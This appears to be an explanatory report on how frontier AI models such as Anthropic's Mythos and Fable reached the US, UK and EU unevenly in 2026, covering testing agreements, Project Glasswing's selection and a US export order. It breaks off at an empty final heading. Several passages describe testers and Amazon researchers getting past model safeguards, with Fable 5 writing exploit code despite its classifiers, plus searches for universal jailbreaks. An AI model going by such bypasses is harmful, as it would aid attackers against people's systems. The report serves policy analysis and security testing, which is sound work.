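# Unequal pre-release access to frontier AI models: the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

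## What is pre-release access, and who had it before 2026?

Pre-release access is any access to an AI model before its developer offers it to the general public. In 2026 it reached different countries months apart. The American company Anthropic gave selected partners a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, had it by late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns a cyber test of 28 July, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, names Mythos 5 as a model in that test. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got the model in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview,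 on 7 April. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a group of large technology and security firms received it then. Measured from that date, ENISA waited five months for a model of this class.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Mythos models are good at reading and changing large codebases, and therefore at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone attacks before a fix exists, but many security specialists use the word more loosely for any flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* uses the looser sense when it says that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days.

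### Testing, defending and selling

The word "access" covers arrangements that have little in common. Testing access lets a government body or evaluator measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. Testers often work with them switched off, because a model's refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether it could write one. Testers can warn their own government and tell the developer what to fix, but they do not certify anything. Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, stressed in *Our First Year* that the institute's tests were not "government safety certificates". Testing a model's ability to break into software, such as a hospital's, also does not repair that software.

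Defensive access allows companies to use a model to find and fix flaws in software. Under Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, companies ran the model over their own code and over software that others depend on. The permission covers security work, not product development. Governments learn nothing about the model from this access unless the companies share their findings.

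General release lets any paying customer, including attackers, build on a model, so developers put fuller safeguards on the public version. Since version 5, Anthropic has sold its public version as Fable and kept the name Mythos for the restricted one. Ticong notes that in the 5.1 generation the two share one underlying model, and that vetted researchers can use Mythos for work that Fable blocks. A country with only the public version can therefore lack the ability that matters most to its network defenders.

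The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) both reported in September that ENISA was evaluating the model. This testing access did not by itself give European banks or power companies access to Mythos 5.

Unequal pre-release access differs from the late product launches that Europeans already knew. Google, for example, kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023 while Ireland's privacy regulator asked questions about it. In that case, European rules delayed a product that the public elsewhere could already use, whereas Mythos was not on general sale in any country.

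### Why a few months matter

A tool that finds flaws is as useful to someone who wants to exploit them as to someone who wants to repair them, so a great deal turns on who searches first. Take a bank that gets such a model three months before attackers have a comparable tool. It can run the model over the code behind its payment system, have its engineers confirm which of the reported flaws are real, and install repairs. When the attackers start looking, they find less. A second bank with the same code and no early access begins its search on the same day as the attackers, who need only one flaw that the bank has not yet reached. (The example is not far-fetched: JPMorganChase was among the launch partners of Project Glasswing.)

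Estimates vary of how long other developers take to catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute has measured a shorter lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. On cyber tasks, two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

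If the 4-to-7-month lag also held for Mythos, a defender who started on the first day would have four to seven months before anyone could download an equivalent model, and one who started three months late would have one to four. This is an extrapolation from two models, and Mythos may prove harder to match than the systems AISI compared them with. Anthropic thinks verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is now the slow part of the work, because models find flaws faster than people can deal with them, so a bank with a three-month head start but too few engineers will use only part of that time.

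### The public bodies

Two of the four public bodies most relevant here exist to test models. One is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It measures what frontier models can do, especially in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and informs governments of the risks. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

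Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute after issuing an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It too has tested models by agreement with their developers.

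The EU splits this work between two bodies. ENISA, founded in 2004, helps member states and EU institutions prevent and handle cyberattacks, and prepares certification schemes for digital products. The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but the AI Office has the legal authority over model developers.

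### Promises, 2023

AI companies first promised early access before AISI existed. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each to let a British task force test its latest models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials were still trying to work out what the phrase meant. They asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, which would have allowed a much deeper inspection. The companies refused to consider it, because weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite the same request from many others. Officials dropped the demand and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

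That left the tests running on the companies' own computers, where staff could in principle watch them and adjust a model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers kept classified information out of their prompts. For example, they asked about a harmless virus to find out whether a model could help with a dangerous one.

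The wider commitment came on 2 November 2023, when ten countries, the EU and ten companies endorsed a statement on testing at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park. The UK government published the statement as *Safety Testing* (2023). China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not endorse this statement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release.

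The text is weaker than that. The participants agreed that testing should happen both before and after deployment, but no company undertook to submit any particular model, and the statement contains no deadlines or penalties. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Countries where a model would only be used could hope to receive the results where sharing was safe and appropriate, though they kept their responsibility to protect their own citizens. The EU was a party to Bletchley from the start, but under the text the leading role went to the governments of countries with developers, above all the United States. Britain's better position came from its side deal. In the same speech Sunak welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen the "privileged access" that the UK already had.

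### A slow start and the first joint tests, 2024

It is hard to say how much pre-release testing took place in the following months. In April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that the institute was already testing models before and after deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). The first results it published, announced that May in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, came from models that were already public. The same month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee voiced concern at suggestions that some developers had not given the institute their models in time. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it urged the next government to name any company that refused and treated refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement, though the wording of the statement would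 have made a breach difficult to prove.

Donelan's claim may still have been accurate. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, which nobody had reported at the time. But of the 16 models that the institute evaluated in its first year, TIME could identify only three that it had tested before release.

Formal American access began in August 2024, when the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed in April to make their testing compatible.

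The American and British institutes' first published joint test evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes had the model for a limited period, separately tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and reported their findings to Anthropic before the launch. The model solved 32.5 percent of the American team's 40 publicly available cyber challenges, while the best older model used for comparison solved 35 percent. On the British team's apprentice-level cyber tasks, it scored 36 percent, against 29 percent for the comparison models. Both teams got past the safeguards with little difficulty. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation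 of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

Those scores help explain why only a small circle of specialists minded who got access first. A bank without early access to the new Sonnet was missing very little, because models already on sale were about as good at breaking into computers. That had changed by April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier frontier models in multi-step simulated attacks.

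### Deeper access, unevenly given, 2025

By 2025, testing access could go well beyond a chat window. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025, describes what the company had given the US and UK governments. Testers received early versions of the filters meant to protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. They could use versions of the models with no protection, full protection, or levels in between. They also saw internal documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses, as well as the filters' live scores for each exchange. Anthropic and the testers spoke daily at critical periods. One attack the testers devised led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards rather than block only that method.

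This account comes from the company, which wanted to praise the partnership, and it includes nothing about model weights. Still, the detail is specific, and it shows why timing matters to testers as well as to defenders. If testers find a flaw before launch, the developer can remove it before any customer or criminal encounters it.

Other developers could give less access, or none at all to a particular model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving it to AISI, as TIME confirmed (relayed in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). In August, 60 British parliamentarians wrote a letter accusing the company of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Fortune, 2025). Sixteen companies had made these commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising among other things to disclose whether outside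 bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The commitments were also voluntary, so the lawmakers could do little more than write the letter.

In October 2025 the junior minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI had tested over 30 models and described the work as voluntary collaboration, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The public could not find out which developers were collaborating on which models. A parliamentary question in January 2026 noted that AISI had received Google's Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government gave no running commentary on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September 2025 the EU had signed the Bletchley statement and had an AI Act and an office to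 enforce it, but Anthropic's account from that month mentions only American and British government testers.

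## Who received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and who chose them?

Anthropic chose the recipients itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and named twelve organisations, including itself, that would use the model to repair software. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. By the end of April, the American government was objecting to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access.

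### The launch

News of the model had leaked in late March, after a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a draft blog post. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic warned in the draft that more models were coming that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

At the launch Anthropic defended holding the model back in similar terms. It said that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. It also said that other developers would soon have such models and that some of them might be careless. Anthropic eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, but it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming Claude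 Opus, a less risky model.

The company published a 244-page model card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, so outsiders could read about the model in detail but could not try it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Most of them make products that the rest of the world depends on, such as operating systems, browsers, chips, cloud services and network equipment. This is the best argument for such a lopsided list, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lisbon also gets the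 repair once it installs the update. The argument is weaker for JPMorganChase, because a bank mostly protects its own systems, which does little for its European competitors.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the partners and the unnamed organisations. An equal split among some 50 recipients would give each about $2 million, but Anthropic did not publish the actual division. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, because volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on.

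Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by the announcement on 7 April. Delays counted from that date, including ENISA's five months, therefore understate the first users' head start.

### How selection worked

According to the brief published criteria, the launch partners ran systems that made up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", and the additional organisations built or maintained critical software infrastructure. Anthropic decided which software was critical and how many organisations it could serve. It described no way for a company to apply or appeal, although maintainers of open-source software could request access through an existing programme.

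Some companies could not have received Mythos Preview under any selection criteria because Anthropic's terms of service barred them. The terms already prohibited use in certain countries, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to companies anywhere that are controlled by firms from those countries. A subsidiary in Singapore, for example, is barred if a Chinese parent owns more than half of it, directly or through other companies. Anthropic named only China as an example, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

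At a conference in Singapore in April, an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report summarised in Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. Anthropic refused, and the Chinese embassy in Washington denied that the request was connected to its government.

The written terms excluded Chinese firms but not a German bank or a French power company, whose access depended on whether Anthropic invited them. This matters to the European dispute because European firms had no written criteria to meet and so could do nothing to qualify.

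American institutions had other routes to the model. Hours after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about it. Several large banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, then began testing it at the officials' urging. Federal agencies asked the White House budget office whether they were allowed to use Mythos, and the office replied that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

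The agencies had reason to ask because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the two sides failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The label is normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was fighting it in court. Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could still deal with the rest of the government, and the White House was negotiating with it separately. By late April the National Security Agency was using Mythos, even though it is part of the Defense Department.

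On launch day, a handful of users in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model and kept using it regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The report relies on one anonymous source and on documents that Bloomberg saw. If the report is right, some hobbyists had access to the model before most of the world's governments did. That would also weaken the case for a short list of approved users, because a short list improves safety only if the developer can keep everyone else out.

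### Was the model as good as Anthropic said?

The organisations left out had lost little if Anthropic had exaggerated what the model could do. Anthropic's central claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly all without human guidance. It described a few that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

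Outsiders could not check most of the rest. Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, for many unrepaired flaws. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in April, but this doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

Critics drew their strongest evidence from Anthropic's own technical report. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4 percent of attempts at writing an exploit that ran code of the attacker's choosing. But the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found the underlying bugs, and the target was an imitation of Firefox without some of its protections. Almost every success depended on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, has since fixed. Without those two bugs, the success rate fell below 5 percent.

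A separate test by outsiders supported the same conclusion. All eight open models they tried could identify one of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, and the smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens. But the testers knew which flaw they were looking for, and recognising a known bug is much easier than searching an operating system for one that nobody has noticed in decades.

Two weeks after the launch, Mozilla, which was not a named launch partner, announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla had every reason to check that the flaws were real before changing its own code. Its result is the strongest evidence against doubts that the model can find genuine flaws in mature software that experts have examined for years.

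Mozilla's count of flaws does not validate Anthropic's Firefox test, though, because that test measured how many attacks the model built. A browser can contain hundreds of real bugs of which an attacker could use only a few. The evidence on attacks comes from other sources. AISI's tests had already shown a clear advance in simulated attacks, and in May employees of the security firm Calif.io said they had used Mythos to create an exploit affecting Apple's M5 chips.

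The severity of the bugs the model found remains in dispute. The security researcher Patrick Garrity reported in September that the model rated about 90 percent of them as high severity, while the software's maintainers put the share closer to 60 percent. In July, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) listed a lack of clarity about what the technology could do among the causes of Washington's erratic policy.

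On balance, Mythos Preview was a real advance in finding flaws, but two easy bugs inflated Anthropic's most striking figure for exploiting them. For a bank judging how much its exclusion mattered, the advance is more important than the inflated figure, because a defender mainly needs to find flaws.

### OpenAI's alternative: apply and prove who you are

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI announced that it would expand Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme it had started in February, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview.

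OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, that the company would automate over time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", a remark that appeared to refer to Anthropic without naming it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the scheme had by 7 May. If a security engineer wants to know whether a published flaw affects her company's servers, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks which software version is running. If OpenAI has verified her as a defender, the same model writes the exploit so that she can test a repair, but will not launch it at a live target. At the highest level, GPT-5.5-Cyber will also launch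 the exploit at a live target. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger checks on the user and monitoring for misuse.

So OpenAI also decided centrally who got its most permissive model. The larger difference is that OpenAI withheld less than Anthropic did. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, but was not meant to be much more capable. An excluded European firm could therefore still use GPT-5.5 for much of its work. Mythos Preview had no public version in April and May, so a firm outside Glasswing had to use an older, weaker Claude model.

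It was probably easier for OpenAI to be generous with access because sharing a less dangerous model carries less risk. GPT-5.4, the model behind the scheme at the time, scored below Mythos Preview in AISI's April tests. OpenAI's openness in April is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done with Mythos.

Anthropic later adopted an approach closer to OpenAI's. In August, it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model, so they cannot ask it for an attack. On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Security teams can apply to the programme without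 an invitation.

### The White House objects, and the list grows

In late April Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson for Bloomberg, confirmed this with its own source, an administration official who spoke anonymously on 29 April.

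According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use of the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cited potential misuse as a further reason and linked the growing anxiety in government to the unauthorised access on launch day.

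Anthropic rejected the point about capacity, with a spokesperson telling Axios in a statement that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Neither side gave figures. Capacity was tight by June, when Anthropic planned to include its new public model in subscriptions for only two weeks and restore it when it had room. But that model was for the general public, and serving 70 more organisations would need much less capacity.

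Better security could address the concern about misuse. A foreign hospital or bank could do nothing about the concern over computing power, because the government would have been acting as a customer protecting its own access. The objection seems to have had no legal force at this stage, but Anthropic announced no expansion for another month.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, an expansion twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it had first worked closely for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not explain how the administration's objections had been met. Anthropic now treated the US government as a party to the decision, and it mentioned no other government in that role.

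The new members included hardware makers and providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic also explained its criteria in more detail than it had in April. Members had to be organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each member had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

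The 100 million figure was not a strict threshold, but it shows which organisations the approach favoured. An attack that blacked out all of Portugal, which has between ten and eleven million inhabitants, would fall far short of it, while an attack on a supplier whose software runs in many countries' power grids would easily exceed it. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it gives low priority to a small country's own infrastructure.

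It is uncertain whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was in this group. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access, but other outlets reported ENISA's access as new in September. These accounts can both be true, because the September reports concern Mythos 5, a later model, and an organisation that Anthropic had selected in June still had to pass the security requirements before it could use anything.

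### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with two products. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the members of Glasswing. The two share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, as do the later 5.1 versions.

Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens when someone appears to be attempting distillation, training a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a switch, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

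Network defenders lost the most from this, because they often need to try an attack before they can test a repair. In Anthropic's evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic judged it comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Customers paid $10 for every million tokens they sent to it and $50 for every million it produced, 60 percent less than Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview. Under one new condition, Anthropic would keep all traffic from both models for 30 days to look for misuse, including traffic sent through other companies' cloud services. A foreign bank or ministry that joined the programme would therefore leave a month's record of its security work with an American company.

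The classifiers mattered because a customer who could get past them would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way to evade the safeguards across many kinds of request. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic thought that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

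It planned to keep giving more organisations access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". A European bank could buy Fable 5 on the day of its release without any such arrangement.

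## How did the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after European customers had first got Fable 5. The department let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign partners.

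### The report from Amazon

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a launch partner of Project Glasswing, found a way of phrasing requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Other companies gave warnings too, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

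The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his concerns to the White House. In July a congresswoman asked about this report when questioning Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI, the American model-testing body, as the office that makes such assessments.

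The government has not published that evaluation. Anthropic has published its own, and the results suggest the opposite. The company gave the same material to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but Amazon took part in the review, and anyone with the report and a few subscriptions could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

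Still, the officials' position had some merit. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and officials who heard of one hole in them on the third day could not know how many more there were. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

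These are reasons for a short pause while someone checks, but not for a ban on foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the same trick. The most likely explanation for the form of the order is that Commerce had a law for restricting exports but none for recalling an unsafe model.

### The letter of 12 June

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about sales to specific Chinese buyers. Nobody had used one on this scale before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world and threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according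 to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The ban applied to foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off its American customers, though the order did not require a licence for them.

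Accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. In a report carried by Dawn, Reuters said its copy of the letter cited officials' fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic also complained of a lack of specific details in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The accounts are compatible if Lutnick named the danger that the law requires him to name but gave no facts to show that it existed. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

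Anthropic complied but objected. Although it agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. This last argument is persuasive if the gap was narrow, but the government has not shared its evidence on that point.

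*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access that weekend with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. The order was also an obstacle for ENISA, which did not get Mythos 5 until September.

The order named only the two version 5 models, and Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue. Glasswing members that still had the earlier Mythos Preview could therefore keep using it, including members outside the United States, though Anthropic did not name any that did. Anthropic had replaced Preview with Mythos 5 only three days before the order, so some members had probably not yet switched. Those members lost little, because Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Preview or only somewhat stronger, but organisations still waiting for their first access were worse off.

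### How using a model became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. Lutnick relied on one provision from each, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The provision in the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The provision in the regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

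US export law has long covered sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department applied the same idea to Claude, so letting a foreigner in Boston use the model counted as sending it abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* compares this to treating access to an AI capability as controlled technical knowledge, and describes it as debatable whether existing law supports the step.

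Treating remote use as an export was newer still. If an analyst in Lyon asks Mythos 5 to examine some code, the model runs on a server in an American data centre, its weights stay there, and she receives text. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that but does not settle the question, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

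The definition of "technology" is a further difficulty. The regulations define it as information required to develop, produce or use an item. A blueprint for a missile part qualifies because it helps someone make the part. Lutnick did not identify the item for which Claude was supposed to be the required information. The government could answer that a model that writes working attacks provides the kind of knowledge the law exists to control. But that would be a reason to control those answers rather than the whole model, which is used mostly for ordinary office work and programming in the case of Fable 5.

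The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Commerce used it to require a licence even for Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. One argument for the government's approach is that a Russian officer could evade a ban limited to Russia by opening an account from an address in Paris. But a requirement to check customers' identities would also have addressed that risk, without requiring a licence for Danes.

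Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives put many of these questions to Lutnick on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether he had met the 2018 Act's requirements of interagency consultation and public notice for controls on emerging technologies. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether anyone had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. Kessler answered part of this at his July hearing, saying that there had been no interagency review and that he thought an is-informed letter did not need one.

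Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, also sued. It asked a court to strike down the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the department's powers. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo. Commerce did not concede the legal point by withdrawing the order, so it could use the same theory again.

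### The rule that Commerce had abandoned

The United States had tried to ration frontier AI by country once before, and more openly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy them, and all other countries faced caps. The rule put ten EU member states, including France and Germany, in the top tier and the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier.

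The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies from the top tier. It did not stop anyone from using such a model over the internet. A bank in Lisbon could have paid to use the model like any other customer. It would have had trouble getting a copy of the weights, but no developer was going to sell it one anyway.

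Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce explained that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. In June 2026 the same department went further than Biden's Diffusion rule, by controlling the use of a model as well as its weights and by making no exception for allies. The June order covered only two models from one company and lasted 18 days, but under the Diffusion rule governments could at least look up which tier their country was in.

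### Back in stages

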